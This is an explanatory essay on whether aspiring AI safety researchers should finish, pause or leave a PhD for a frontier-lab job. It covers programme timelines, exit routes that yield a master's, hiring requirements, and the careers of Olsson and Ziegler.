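# Combining a PhD with safety work at an AI company

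## What does a PhD provide, and which parts can be had separately?

A PhD is the highest degree that universities award. A student earns it by doing several years of original research under an academic supervisor and writing up the results in a thesis, which a panel of experts examines. In artificial intelligence, it has long been the usual way into a research career.

A handful of companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable AI models. These frontier labs hire researchers and engineers with and without PhDs, some of whom do safety work, which is research or engineering meant to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. A student who wants to do this work can finish a PhD first, skip it and look for a job, or try to combine parts of both. Whether combining them makes sense depends on what a PhD provides and when in the programme the student gets each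 part.

### How a doctorate runs

American universities admit doctoral students with only a bachelor's degree, so the first two years resemble a master's course with research attached. According to Stanford's *Doctor of Philosophy* page for computer science, a first-year student rotates among up to three professors and settles on a permanent adviser by the end of the year. Courses can run into the third year, and by the spring of that year the student should also pass a qualifying exam, which tests depth of knowledge in the planned dissertation area. A thesis proposal is due by the spring of the fourth year, followed by the dissertation and a final oral exam. Stanford lists the programme as six years long.

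UC Berkeley's *EECS Graduate Handbook* (2024) requires PhD students in electrical engineering and computer sciences to take an extra exam, an oral preliminary, no later than their third semester. In the later qualifying exam, most students defend a thesis proposal before a committee of four. Computer science students usually take it by the end of their fourth year. Since 1975, only 6 per cent of Berkeley students have failed it at the first attempt.

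Candidacy usually means the stage after the exams, when only the dissertation remains. Students at UC Santa Cruz typically reach it in the third year and submit the dissertation at the end of the sixth. But Stanford's computer science students file for candidacy by the end of their second year, before the qualifying exam, so they may still have courses and an exam ahead. Filing there brings a larger stipend and gives students five years to complete all remaining requirements, according to Stanford University's *PhD* pages. Anyone who plans to leave "after candidacy" will need to know how their own department uses the term.

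In practice, a computing doctorate in the US takes about six years. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, a US federal agency, surveys new doctorate recipients every year. Its *Computer and information science research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex* reports that 2,595 people received doctorates in computing from American universities in 2024. The median time was 5.7 years from the start of the doctoral programme, or 7.0 from the start of graduate school. Both medians cover only people who finished, so they don't show how likely a new student is to finish.

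British doctorates are shorter, partly because students do more of the preparation before they start. Applicants to the University of Oxford's *DPhil in Computer Science* (DPhil is Oxford's name for a PhD) need either a four-year undergraduate degree or a three-year one plus a master's. The course normally takes three to four years. Students start as probationers and apply to transfer to full doctoral status, normally by their fourth term and by their sixth at the latest. A second assessment, called confirmation, follows within nine terms of admission. At both stages, two assessors other than the supervisor normally interview the student. Students must submit their thesis within four years of admission and defend it orally before two examiners.

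In continental Europe, a PhD also commonly takes three to four years after a master's, but candidates' legal status varies. Times Higher Education's *Doctorates more professionalised, candidate status still unclear* reports a survey of European institutions in which 86 per cent of respondents said their doctoral candidates had student status. Respondents could choose more than one answer, and some candidates are employees as well as students, or employees only.

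The Netherlands is the clearest case of the employee model. Since July 2018, the collective labour agreement there has set employed PhD candidates' contracts at four years, according to *Start of the PhD trajectory* by PNN, the Dutch PhD candidates' network. A variant combines a two-year research master's with a three-year PhD. Candidates employed by the University of Amsterdam's mathematics institute have no student status and pay no tuition, according to the university's *PhD students employed by KdVI*. Dutch universities also accept candidates funded by scholarships, an outside employer or their own savings, and Maastricht University's *PhD structure in the Netherlands* says that all candidates meet the same standard and get the same degree.

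### What comes in the package, and when

The degree is the only part of a PhD that comes at the very end, and a student who does five years of excellent research but never submits a dissertation doesn't get it. American students often earn a master's first, though. NCSES found that 73.3 per cent of the 2024 doctorate recipients had earned a master's, and 49.8 per cent had earned one at the university that later gave them the doctorate. At Berkeley the master's is optional, and many doctoral students add it along the way.

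A PhD student's funding starts at once and lasts only as long as the student stays in good standing. Among people who received doctorates in 2024, 84.9 per cent had received tuition remission, meaning the university waived some or all of their fees. In a post arguing that more future safety researchers should do PhDs, Gleave, Ortega and McGowan describe the money as basically guaranteed for three to five years, long enough to try two or more ambitious and risky lines of research. The post mainly gives the opinion of Adam Gleave, a safety researcher who did a PhD. At Berkeley, however, a student's summer funding generally depends on the adviser, and a student who can't find a permanent adviser has to leave the programme.

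Student status also begins on the first day and ends with enrolment. Companies reserve some research posts for enrolled students. More importantly for many people, student status lets them remain in the country. Temporary visa holders earned 57.7 per cent of the computing doctorates awarded in the United States in 2024, and someone on a student visa who drops out may have to leave.

PhD students at Stanford and Berkeley get an adviser within the first year. A useful reference takes longer, because the adviser needs to have seen some of the student's work.

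Publications are the easiest part of a PhD to get separately, provided that the employer allows publication. Researchers can publish at any time, and papers stay on their record whether or not a degree follows. Increasingly, they publish before starting a PhD. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, says in *AI safety technical research* that getting into a top-20 machine learning programme probably takes something like a first-author workshop paper and a third-author paper at a major conference.

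It is harder to say when the training happens, because students learn its two parts at different times. They learn to run research early, which includes implementing an idea, designing the experiments and writing up. Learning to choose research comes later and depends on research taste, the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing. Gleave and colleagues advise students to spend the first year or two mostly on other people's ideas, with close feedback, before switching to their own. A student who followed that schedule and left after two years would know how to run an experiment but would have had little practice in deciding which one to run. The schedule is advice about how to use a PhD rather than a measurement of when people learn each skill, and researchers disagree about how much the last years add.

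Gleave, a committed defender of the PhD, says it does very little to teach students to judge whether a result matters for safety, since academic incentives have little to do with effects outside academia. He suggests remedies such as an internship on a company's safety team.

### Research leads and research contributors

The value of these parts depends on the job a student wants. A research lead generates and selects research ideas and decides how to respond to results. A research contributor mainly carries out research others have proposed, often as an engineer. 80,000 Hours makes the same distinction and adds that contributors to experimental work need to be very good programmers, while leads program less but need stronger research taste and a better grasp of theory.

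Gleave's argument for the PhD is about training research leads. Testing a research idea can take six months, so a student working alone learns only about twice a year whether an idea was good, and develops judgement very slowly. An experienced mentor can often say at once how promising an idea is and why, so a student who brings a new proposal every week gets weekly feedback. Gleave thinks most people need at least an hour of such mentoring every other week. Universities are set up to provide it, and in his view professors in top departments are comparable to senior team leads at the best industry labs. A contributor at a company gets less practice at proposing and judging ideas, because management often sets the research agenda.

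For contributors, the argument weighs against a PhD. Gleave and colleagues say that a PhD is not the best preparation for most roles in the field, and that an engineer on a great team learns execution skills faster than a doctoral student.

Gleave and the 80,000 Hours guide both point out that most research leads have PhDs, but this is weak evidence that leads need the training. Doctoral programmes select people who already show research promise, and many of them might have become leads anyway. The two sources are also not independent, since Gleave reviewed the guide. He comes close to conceding the point about selection in reply to a reader who complained that many PhDs teach bad methods and obscure writing. He answers that even students with flawed advisers mostly became fine researchers, but allows that admissions might explain much of this. His better reply is that a PhD drills students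 in habits such as running an experimental baseline and reporting confidence intervals, which he often finds missing from the work of safety researchers who have had neither a PhD nor close mentoring.

According to 80,000 Hours, contributors can also become leads without a doctorate, and the boundary between the two roles is increasingly blurry at some large labs.

### What a frontier lab offers instead

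The labs' main attraction for a safety researcher is access to their models. Staff can study a system before its release, sometimes during training, and can examine its internal workings, while outsiders see only its answers. They also have far more computing power for training and testing large models. And they learn early which problems are appearing in the newest systems, including some the company never describes in public.

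University groups can still download open-weight models, whose internal parameters anyone may inspect, and pay to query commercial ones. The gap may hardly matter for theoretical work. It matters most for research on how the newest models behave and how training made them that way, which makes up a good deal of safety work. 80,000 Hours concludes that the best way to learn experimental research, especially for contributors, is to work somewhere that combines high-quality engineering with cutting-edge research, and it names the three labs above as probably the top companies for this. It also warns that working at a leading AI company carries some risk of doing harm.

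If the choice is all or nothing, a PhD gives a student five or six years of training in leading research, mostly away from the newest models. A job at an AI company offers work close to those models but may never give the same practice in choosing what to work on.

This choice is harder if transformative AI may arrive soon. A student who starts an American PhD in autumn 2026 and takes the median time will finish around the middle of 2032. Gleave and colleagues estimate that becoming a research lead takes around five years by any path. They reason that the investment looks unattractive if transformative AI arrives within five years, but that if it arrives in ten, about five years remain to use the skill. 80,000 Hours gives AI timelines less weight than personal fit, partly because a student can do useful work during a PhD and can drop out fairly easily if the outlook changes.

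### The four combined routes

That last point assumes that a PhD comes apart without too much loss. Four arrangements rely on the same assumption to different degrees.

Leaving with a master's means ending the doctoral programme early, taking a master's degree for the work already done, and joining a lab as an ordinary employee. On a leave of absence, the student takes a lab job during an approved pause in enrolment, with a stated route back. Placements during the degree let the student stay enrolled. They include internships; student researcher posts, in which a company employs the student for a fixed period to do research; and lab fellowships, which offer fixed-term funding and mentoring from a lab's staff but not regular employment there. In an industrial doctorate, a university awards the PhD while a company employs or funds the student and co-supervises the thesis.

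| Route | Who employs the student | Does enrolment continue? | Is a doctorate still expected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving with a master's | The lab | No | No |
| Leave of absence | The lab | Paused | Yes, if the student returns |
| Placement during the degree | The company; in a lab fellowship, not the lab | Usually | Yes |
| Industrial doctorate | The company, or the university with company money | Yes, where candidates enrol as students | Yes |

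Students can move from one route to another. Someone who takes leave and never goes back has in effect chosen the first route, perhaps without getting a master's. The industrial doctorate is established in the Netherlands, though it may look the most unusual of the four from California. AcademicTransfer's *Facts & figures* lists four standard categories of PhD candidate, one of which is people whose employer lets them do a PhD during working hours. Casimir Research School's *PhD* page says that a thesis may be based on research done in an industrial laboratory.

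## How much of a PhD's value comes before the degree is awarded?

A student who leaves a PhD for a lab job after two or three years loses little besides the degree if most of the useful training comes early, but misses most of that training if it comes late. Adam Gleave and Neel Nanda, both established safety researchers, disagree about when it comes, though they agree on more than their main advice suggests.

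### Gleave's case for the later years

In *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD* (2024), Gleave, Ortega and McGowan list research leads among the field's main shortages. Gleave, who now runs the safety research non-profit FAR.AI, thinks that few people can develop a convincing new research agenda, and that people learn to do so only by working on a variety of projects and seeing which ideas fail.

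Gleave wants students to learn both from a mentor's quick verdict on each idea and from predicting what the mentor will say and why. He then wants them to do the same with other professors, postdocs and senior students, who will assess projects differently. Eventually the student's judgement starts to differ from the adviser's, which Gleave takes as a sign that the student is on the way to becoming a research lead.

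Gleave doesn't discuss leaving partway through, but his schedule for a PhD implies that students who leave early miss much of the practice at pursuing their own ideas. Once students have switched to their own ideas, he wants them to move gradually from single projects to a research agenda. A student who switched at the start of the third year and finished in 5.7 years, the American median, would get almost four years of this practice, enough for about seven six-month projects. If they left at the end of the third year, they would get one year, enough for two.

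Gleave's comments on companies make the loss from leaving a PhD early look worse. Since people often learn engineering faster at a company, he suggests that a future research lead might spend a year or two there as a research contributor before starting a PhD. Many well-run academic labs give new students a similar apprenticeship under senior students or postdocs, and someone who arrives with experience may be able to skip it. So a job can replace the beginning of a PhD fairly well. On this view, a student who begins a PhD and then leaves for a company has the order backwards, because they learn to run experiments where that takes longer and leave the university just as it becomes useful for learning to choose them. Working first and starting the PhD later would fit the argument better, although Gleave warns that the pay cut will hurt.

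Gleave estimates that becoming a research lead takes about five years, but he gives no data on how much is learned in each year. A student might learn most of what a mentor can teach from the first 50 proposals, in which case the last two years add little. A student who leaves early for a lab job can also keep learning this way if the job lets them continue proposing projects and hearing what is wrong with them.

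### Nanda's case for leaving

Neel Nanda runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, which studies the inner workings of AI models to explain their behaviour. His only degree is an undergraduate one. In September 2025 he told the 80,000 Hours podcast that people often assume they need to finish a PhD, which he called "completely false". He sees a PhD as a place to gain skills. If a student gets the chance to do research at a serious organisation and expects it to go better than the PhD, his advice is "You're done. You're done early. Leave." He had recently persuaded Josh Engels, a PhD student in interpretability, to drop out a few years early and join his team, though he admits he is very biased about whether that was the right decision.

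Nanda also concedes that the field still needs people who can set new research agendas, and that a PhD is often the better environment for learning to do so. Students can work on more or less what they like, and supervisors tend to mind this less than managers would. Some of the researchers he most respects recommend PhDs for this reason.

That is most of what Gleave argues. Nanda only advises students to leave for something they expect to go better. Gleave could accept that rule and reply that a student who wants to become a research lead will seldom get such an offer. So the two mainly disagree about how often a lab job beats the remaining years of a PhD.

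A student weighing a job offer against staying in a PhD can easily see the salary and the colleagues right away, but the value of two more years of choosing projects may take years to show.

The answer also depends on the field. Gleave says that working without a mentor may be only a small disadvantage in areas such as mechanistic interpretability, where experiments produce results quickly, and a much larger one where projects are slow. Nanda and Engels both work in interpretability. Nanda's idea of research taste includes not only choosing a project but also designing a good experiment, which a researcher can learn from feedback within days or weeks, and picking the most promising direction within a project, which takes weeks or perhaps months. Judging whether the whole project was a good idea takes months. A student who leaves after three years may therefore have developed a good deal of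 taste in experiments but rather little in research agendas.

Nanda's career shows that someone can lead a team without a PhD, but he attributes most of his success to luck. He entered interpretability when very few people worked on it, so he quickly became one of the most experienced. A few months after he joined Google DeepMind as an individual researcher, the team's lead stepped down and he took over. The field is much larger today, so students who join it can't count on standing out for their experience so quickly, or on a lead position opening up.

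If people really can leave whenever they like, starting a PhD is a small commitment. *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)*, a post for junior safety researchers considering a start in autumn 2025, makes this case, arguing that applying takes fairly little effort and that students can leave if they find something better.

In practice, quitting can be hard. *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an essay by someone who quit a German doctorate in technical AI safety, warns that a PhD locks people in for three to seven years, depending on the country, but later reminds them that they don't need to finish. Both points can be right, because much of what keeps students in place is emotional. They feel they are failing or letting people down, and some stay when they should leave. Before starting the PhD, the essayist had decided to review the choice later. When the time came, they were unhappy and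 unproductive and no longer believed the work had much impact, and the earlier decision made it easier to leave.

### Can a student get the same feedback elsewhere?

The essayist also disputes Gleave's central claim that a PhD gives students fast feedback. In the essayist's experience, projects last months or years, and students find out whether the work succeeded long after it ends. They may see their supervisor once a week, and the supervisor may not be an expert in their area. A company usually offers more check-ins and a team to learn from.

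Gleave and the essayist both picture roughly one meeting a week, but they disagree about what counts as feedback. The essayist means publication or a company adopting the work, while Gleave means a mentor's prediction about whether an idea will succeed. A prediction arrives sooner but is only as good as the mentor. Gleave doesn't expect academic mentors to be much help in judging whether a result matters for safety, so a student could meet with one every week and learn very little about that.

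Some students also get little practice at choosing what to work on, however long they stay. The essayist warns that professors sometimes hire a student for a particular project they have a grant for, and that others reject most of a student's ideas. Computing power limits the choice too. The essayist regularly dropped ideas for experiments that needed more computing power than the university had, but calls this a medium-sized problem overall, since academics can show that an idea works on smaller models.

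A reader with a doctorate in cognitive psychology and neuroscience objected to Gleave and colleagues, estimating that PhD students usually spend less than 1 per cent of their working time developing and evaluating research programmes. But the minimum Gleave asks for is also small. An hour of mentoring every other week comes to 26 hours a year, or about 1.3 per cent of a 2,000-hour working year. The valuable part of a PhD may well take up this little time. Whether it happens at all matters more, and the same reader thought that most advisers were too stressed to spend much time on training.

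If an hour of mentoring a fortnight is what's scarce, universities aren't the only places that could provide it. Nanda supervises junior researchers through MATS, a programme that matches newcomers to AI safety with experienced mentors. About every six months he takes on eight people, puts them in pairs and sees each pair for an hour and a half a week, which takes six hours of his week in total. They write the code, and he helps them decide what to do next. That takes him little time, and they would find it hard to do as well alone. Wiblin, who interviewed him for the podcast, says that seven of the 50 or so people he has mentored now work at major AI companies. That figure doesn't show how many of them can set a research agenda, or how many had also been PhD students. Another of Gleave's readers pointed out that MATS mentoring lasts a limited time, whereas a PhD student is mentored for years,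 and that good research taste probably takes years to develop.

A permanent job could provide years of mentoring if the manager is willing. Nanda says he gives his team some freedom to choose their research, partly because his life is easier when they are good at choosing it, but he says other teams may want someone who only does engineering or who works on a very specific agenda. One reader of Gleave's post, who had joined OpenAI without an undergraduate degree, reported being mentored directly by a manager and spending substantial time on their own research directions. They called their case unusual. Another reader, who knew Google and DeepMind only through friends, doubted that such companies were a natural place to train researchers from scratch.

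Universities may also be losing mentors. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that the labs are drawing away both professors and students. If an adviser leaves for a company in a student's third year, the student may lose the mentorship that, Gleave argues, makes the later years worth staying for.

So "PhD or lab?" is too coarse a question for anyone with an actual offer. Nanda thinks that differences between teams usually matter more than the difference between academia and industry, and that the most famous supervisors are often the worst because they have no time. Gleave also thinks the choice depends on the specific options, and would take an engineering job at a top safety non-profit over a PhD at a low-ranked university where nobody works on safety. Both tell students to talk to a supervisor's current students. Someone deciding whether to leave should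 ask the future manager's team how often they discuss new ideas with the manager, and whether anyone has ever been able to pursue one.

### When the training is bad

The argument so far has assumed that more years of a PhD do no harm, but the reader who complained to Gleave about bad methods and obscure writing disagreed. The reader added that many PhDs encourage students to treat ideas as property to fight over and sometimes reward fraud. The reader concluded that a student who can't find an honest and capable adviser should take almost any other job.

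Gleave agrees that students should avoid such advisers "at all costs", and recommends asking an adviser's current students hard questions before accepting a place. But he rejects the conclusion, because students also learn from lab mates, postdocs, lecturers and the reviewers of their papers. He also thinks students learn good experimental habits even in a mediocre PhD, such as repeating a run from different random starting points to check that the result wasn't a fluke.

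These habits are real benefits, but a student picks them up early. Anyone who has taken two or three papers through peer review has probably acquired them and will keep them at a lab. Gleave's defence of mediocre PhDs is therefore a better argument for starting one than for finishing it. His case for the later years depends on having an adviser with good judgement. Without one, those years mostly bring more exposure to bad habits.

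The last years can also serve the supervisor more than the student. Nanda has heard of supervisors who try to delay their students' graduation to keep them working. He and Gleave both acknowledge that many PhD students are miserable. Gleave thinks part of the cause is learning to lead research, which is hard anywhere because feedback is scarce. But the essayist's experience suggests that an unhappy student may also stop learning much. If so, the student would not get the four more years of practice that the calculation assumes.

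### What employers ask for

A student could learn everything useful by the third year and still need the degree to get hired. This seems to be less of a problem for jobs at AI companies than it once was. In 2018 Jan Leike, then a safety researcher at DeepMind, recommended a machine learning PhD because the field's biggest shortage was of people who had one. Even then, he wanted people with a PhD "or equivalent experience" (Wiblin and Harris, 2018, *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher*).

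Nanda says that labs now care mainly about research ability, preferably proven by a track record, and engineering skill. He calls a paper a portable credential. It counts no matter where the author wrote it, as long as someone takes the time to see that it is good. A PhD from a prestigious group still helps, because busy people use it to decide whose work to read. By this account, a student earns most of a PhD's value as a credential paper by paper, well before the degree is awarded.

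Scale AI's job posting for a *Research Scientist, Safety Post Training* fits his description. Scale AI supplies data and evaluations to frontier labs but isn't one itself. Ideally, it wants candidates with published machine learning research and at least three years' experience of difficult machine learning problems, in research or product development. The posting doesn't list a degree among its main or optional criteria, although education can affect the salary. If Scale AI counts doctoral research as experience, a fourth-year student with good papers could meet both criteria without finishing the PhD.

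IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes a 2026 opening for a safety researcher at OpenAI, paying $295,000 to $445,000. The researcher would work on problems that may not exist yet, such as the risks from AI systems that help to build their successors. OpenAI wrote that it was especially important for people in this role to be "tasteful and strategic". A news report about the posting can't establish whether OpenAI also wants a degree. But the wording is relevant to anyone thinking of leaving a PhD early, because Gleave expects students to develop taste in the later years, and a lab that doesn't ask for a degree could still reject an applicant who lacks taste.

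Two postings are far too few to show how AI companies hire in general. Readers of Gleave's post, some of them apparently lab staff, reported around 2024 that OpenAI and Anthropic often hired people without PhDs. They thought that DeepMind had required a PhD for research scientists, though not for research engineers, and was relaxing the rule. These reports are second-hand and now old. Some funded training programmes also take people without a PhD. Larkin (2026) reports in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* that most programmes on her list plainly tell applicants they don't need one, though she chose programmes that were open to outsiders.

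Universities are the clear exception, because anyone who wants to become a professor needs the degree, as *Why You Shouldn’t Do a PhD* concedes. It adds that a PhD can lend credibility in AI governance and may help with promotion in some organisations. A student who might later want to move from a lab to a university or a government institute should check the degree requirements there before leaving the PhD, while it is still easy to finish.

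### Why most research leads can have PhDs when many staff don't

Most research leads may have PhDs, but leads are a small part of the staff, and labs also employ many people without PhDs. The essayist notes that the heads of the interpretability teams at both Google and Anthropic have no graduate degree. All of this could be true even if a PhD were worth nothing as training.

In an invented example, a lab has 100 safety staff, 40 of whom showed exceptional research promise as undergraduates. Thirty of those 40 did PhDs, as did ten of the other 60. One in five of the promising people becomes a research lead, whether or not they did a PhD, and nobody else does.

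| | Staff | Research leads |
|---|---|---|
| With a PhD | 40 | 6 |
| Without a PhD | 60 | 2 |

In this lab, having a PhD didn't affect anyone's chances of becoming a lead. PhD holders are still four and a half times as likely as the others to be leads, and they make up three-quarters of the leads but less than half of the staff.

Real PhDs surely teach something, but the example shows that the headline figure proves little. Careers advice can also blur the distinction between what a PhD teaches and the promise someone needs to get into one. *AI safety technical research career review*, from 2023, said that a top-ten machine learning PhD would put readers on track to become a research lead if they could get into one. Someone who can get into such a programme has shown unusual promise before the training starts.

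People who lead teams now also tend to be older, and often started their careers when employers cared more about the degree. If Leike's advice in 2018 was typical, many of today's leads would have PhDs because ambitious researchers were then expected to get one. The proportion of leads with PhDs could fall as younger people are promoted, even if the degree remains just as useful.

Selection also makes people who skipped the PhD look more successful than they typically are. A lab that hires someone without one has usually seen other evidence of ability, such as papers or impressive code. People who skipped the PhD and never produced such evidence aren't hired, so comparisons of lab staff leave them out. Nanda, whom critics cite, came through a severe filter, and a typical student who skips or leaves a PhD should expect to do less well.

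Neither fact is much help to a student halfway through a PhD. It would be more useful to compare students who had similar lab offers in their third year, some of whom left and some of whom stayed. Comparing everyone who leaves with everyone who finishes would mislead a student with a good offer, because students leave for opposite reasons. Engels left because a lab was already convinced he was excellent, and the essayist left because the PhD was going badly.

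## What do you keep if you leave with a master's?

A student who leaves a PhD early keeps their published papers and the skills they learned. Whether they also get a new degree depends on the department's rules, and often on whether they did the paperwork before leaving.

Doctoral students at American universities can earn a master's along the way and continue the PhD, or take a terminal master's, which ends the doctorate. The University at Buffalo, for instance, lists these as separate requests. The first option is better for someone hoping for a lab job, because a student who already has the master's can leave whenever the right offer comes.

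### How to claim the degree

Computer science PhD students at Stanford who don't yet have an MS can add one for a $125 fee. According to the university, they can petition for it once they have an adviser, have met the foundation and breadth requirements and have reached candidacy. To receive the degree, they must also complete 45 units, have a GPA of at least 3.0 and pass the qualifying exam.

This route to a master's requires the exam, which at Stanford can come up to a year after candidacy. Someone who leaves before the exam gets no master's this way, even after two years of good work.

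Students must petition a quarter before they want the master's degree, and under Stanford's *Graduate Program Changes* they can do so only while enrolled. Anyone who has already left must reapply for admission. A student who agrees to start at a lab next month could therefore miss out on the degree, so it's worth asking for a later start date.

Adding the master's doesn't end the PhD. The department tells students not to tick the box for discontinuing their current programme. Once they have the master's, they file a separate request to withdraw permanently. Stanford warns that students who use the ordinary petition to drop every programme will have discrepancies in their tuition and enrolment.

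A student who hasn't passed the exam shouldn't count on switching to the master's programme without asking the department first. Stanford's general rules let students ask to change programmes within a department, but Stanford CS's *Additional/Change of Degree* tells current students who want a master's to apply in the same way as outsiders.

MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department makes the master's a step in the doctorate. Its *Road to the PhD* recommends that students submit a master's thesis by the end of their fourth term, before they take the research qualifying exam. Its *Graduate Program Requirements* also calls for 66 units of coursework, including at least four graduate-level subjects. A student who keeps to this schedule can leave after two years with a master's and a finished piece of research. The supervisor has to approve and sign the thesis, so it helps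 to stay on good terms until then.

Other universities have a form for moving from the doctorate to a terminal master's. At William & Mary in Virginia, the student and the programme's director of graduate studies both sign the *Change of Status Form*, which is due by the last day of classes for the semester.

### When there is no new degree

Students who arrive with a master's may leave without another degree. In the NCSES figures given earlier, nearly a quarter of the people who received American computing doctorates in 2024 had earned a master's only at another university. Stanford's rule would bar those with an MS from earning a second one in computer science.

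Doctorates that require a master's on entry, as most do in continental Europe, have the same problem. An employed PhD candidate in the Netherlands who resigns after two years leaves with two years of work experience and perhaps some papers, but normally no extra degree.

In Britain, a doctoral student who stops early can often transfer to a research master's, such as an MPhil, but usually still has to write a shorter thesis and have it examined. A student with a job offer from an AI lab may need several more months to write it, or have to finish it in the evenings after starting the job. At Stanford, a student who has met the master's requirements mostly just needs to file forms.

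### Leaving after two years or during candidacy

The master's is worth no more to a student who leaves in the fourth year than to one who leaves as soon as they have it. This is roughly what students in the two departments can take with them if they keep to the expected schedule:

| Student leaves at the end of | MIT EECS | Stanford computer science |
|---|---|---|
| Year two | Master's | Master's only if they have already passed the qualifying exam |
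| Year three | Master's | Master's |
| Year four, with a thesis proposal done | Master's, possibly an Engineer degree | Master's |

The Engineer degree is an MIT award between the master's and the doctorate. It requires 162 units and a thesis, though a very good master's thesis can satisfy the thesis requirement. A few American institutions recognize the later stages of a PhD in another way. According to *Transfer to Master degree (MPhil or MSBS)*, the Icahn School of Medicine offers an MPhil to doctoral students who leave after defending their thesis proposal. Icahn is a biomedical school, so a computer science department may not have an equivalent.

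A student who stays until candidacy gains mostly papers, a stronger reference and practice at choosing research. These may be very valuable, but they won't appear on a degree certificate.

The student also gives up more by leaving later, because the doctorate is closer. If the degree takes the median 5.7 years, a student has 3.7 years left after year two and only 1.7 after year four. An offer that justifies giving up the degree after year two may not justify it after year four. That is a strong reason to look for a way to pause instead, and MIT EECS's *Academic Milestones for PhD in EECS* (2025) names professional leaves as an option for its doctoral students.

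The stipend stops at either point because it depends on enrolment, and a student who moves to a master's programme to finish the requirements should check who will pay for the last term. External fellowships usually require enrolment as well. The US National Science Foundation's graduate fellowship provides three years of funding, and a fellow who leaves graduate school after using one year would normally forfeit the other two. A lab salary will more than replace this money, but a student who later returns can't assume the fellowship will still be available.

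International students at Berkeley have a further reason to be careful about leaving after they advance to candidacy. They are charged extra non-resident tuition throughout the degree, but UC Berkeley may waive all of it for the three years after they advance. If a student leaves at that point, they or their adviser's grant will already have paid the charge for the earlier years, and the student will miss the years when it may be waived.

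### Getting back in

Someone who withdraws permanently from Stanford can apply for reinstatement in their old programme, which the department has to approve, or apply through admissions for a new one. Both routes require a fee, and neither guarantees a place. The student's old adviser may also have no money or have filled the position.

Reapplying is also slow. American programmes typically have December deadlines for entry the following autumn, so someone who decides in January 2027 that the lab job was a mistake would apply in December 2027, start in autumn 2028 and, at the median pace, finish in 2034. They would also need about three references, and admissions committees will wonder what the first adviser thinks.

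A student who later returns to a PhD may be able to count some earlier credit. Stanford's computer science department lets students use up to 45 units of transfer or master's credit, a third of the 135 units the PhD requires. Coursework is easier to carry over than the rest of the degree. The student may have to find another adviser and pass the exams again, and will need a new thesis topic if the research has moved on. Anyone who thinks they might return should ask for written confirmation, before withdrawing, of which exams would still count and for how long.

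### Olsson and Ziegler

Catherine Olsson and Daniel Ziegler are probably the best-known examples of people who left PhDs for jobs at AI labs. *PhD or programming?* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) is a long interview with both of them. Only Olsson left her PhD with a master's.

Olsson had studied computer science and brain science at MIT before starting a PhD in computational neuroscience at New York University. She had a good lab and a good project but was unhappy for a long time without knowing why. She later put her unhappiness down to solitary work, slow feedback and not having anything in particular she was trying to change in the world. Eventually she realised she was "allowed to just leave". She would have left after two years, but NYU was less lenient than Stanford about leaves of absence, so she spent a third year trying to make the PhD work.

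In spring 2016 she wrote to Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder she knew slightly from MIT, to ask whether he had any jobs. OpenAI gave her a trial project, which she did in the afternoons and evenings. She then moved to San Francisco without a firm offer, and OpenAI hired her as a software engineer. Wiblin introduces her as having left with a master's, and she doesn't correct him. She went on to Google Brain, which was one of Google's AI research groups, and later to Anthropic.

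Ziegler went on leave after two weeks at Stanford. He knew little machine learning, had no research agenda of his own, and had just had a frightening result from a genetic test, which turned out to be a false alarm. He took a couple of months off, did some small projects and then spent six weeks preparing for an interview at OpenAI. He and a housemate read one or two papers a day from a list of about 50 on deep reinforcement learning, in which AI systems learn by trial and error. He also picked a handful to reproduce in code, sometimes working 12 hours a day. OpenAI hired him for its safety team, and he also had an offer from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety non-profit.

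Ziegler can't have earned a master's at Stanford in two weeks, and he didn't need one. METR's *Daniel Ziegler*, a staff biography from an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, refers to his "undergraduate and Master's years at MIT". His preparation also took longer than the six weeks of reading papers that Wiblin contrasts with the four to seven years a PhD might have taken. He had already programmed for years and done serious research on proving software correct, and the six weeks taught him a new subfield. The years at Stanford would have been more than preparation too, since he had hoped to do useful safety research there.

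Neither of them left to become a research lead. Olsson's first projects at OpenAI were a set of game environments for training AI systems and a way to measure progress at the video game *Dota 2*, which wasn't directly safety work. Ziegler mostly implemented ideas from OpenAI's research scientists. In 2018, both said they were learning more at work than they would have in a PhD. But Olsson also said she couldn't yet choose a research direction and lead it alone, and Ziegler hoped to develop his own agenda. This fits Gleave's view of what people learn at companies.

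The gap wasn't permanent for Ziegler. According to METR, he spent three years at OpenAI and two at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and then led METR's research on AI agents. So he took at least five years to reach that role, in line with Gleave's estimate.

### Could someone do the same in 2026?

Both joined the field when it was much smaller. OpenAI's safety team had about six people in 2018, and Ziegler was its first research engineer. He thought if he had turned the job down, the team would have had one engineer fewer for at least six months. The team was also about to advertise for a general software engineer who didn't need to know any machine learning. Olsson was careful to say that the path might be shorter than people thought "at least right now, in 2018".

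In 2024, *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* described the safety job market as very competitive. The Scale AI and OpenAI postings described earlier aren't quite comparable to Ziegler's job, because they are for researchers and his was an engineering job. Engineers may still need less research experience. But reproducing a few well-known papers probably wouldn't get someone one of these research jobs. A third-year student with good papers of their own is in a much better position, but also has more to lose by leaving.

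Stories like these also come mostly from people who succeeded. The guests on a podcast about fast routes into AI safety are people who found one, so a student who left NYU in 2016, moved to San Francisco and didn't get the job wouldn't be on it. *How to become an AI safety researcher*, which draws on interviews with 11 people, has the same problem. Three of the 11 had dropped out of PhDs, and the post repeats a joke that dropping out is the qualification for the field. It also warns that the sample isn't random and that survivorship bias matters. One of the three, William Saunders, left before writing a thesis and later joined OpenAI. Like Ziegler, he already had a master's, and he had also worked at Google for a year and a half before starting the PhD.

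A student can copy how Olsson and Ziegler limited their risks. Olsson tried the work before she committed to it, and Ziegler went on leave, which is much easier to reverse than withdrawal. In the current market, a student would be wise to go further and have a signed offer before giving up their PhD place.

### What a departure costs other people

Bilal Chughtai also warns in *You should consider applying to PhDs (soon!)* that dropping out might upset the adviser and "have bad second order effects for the safety community".

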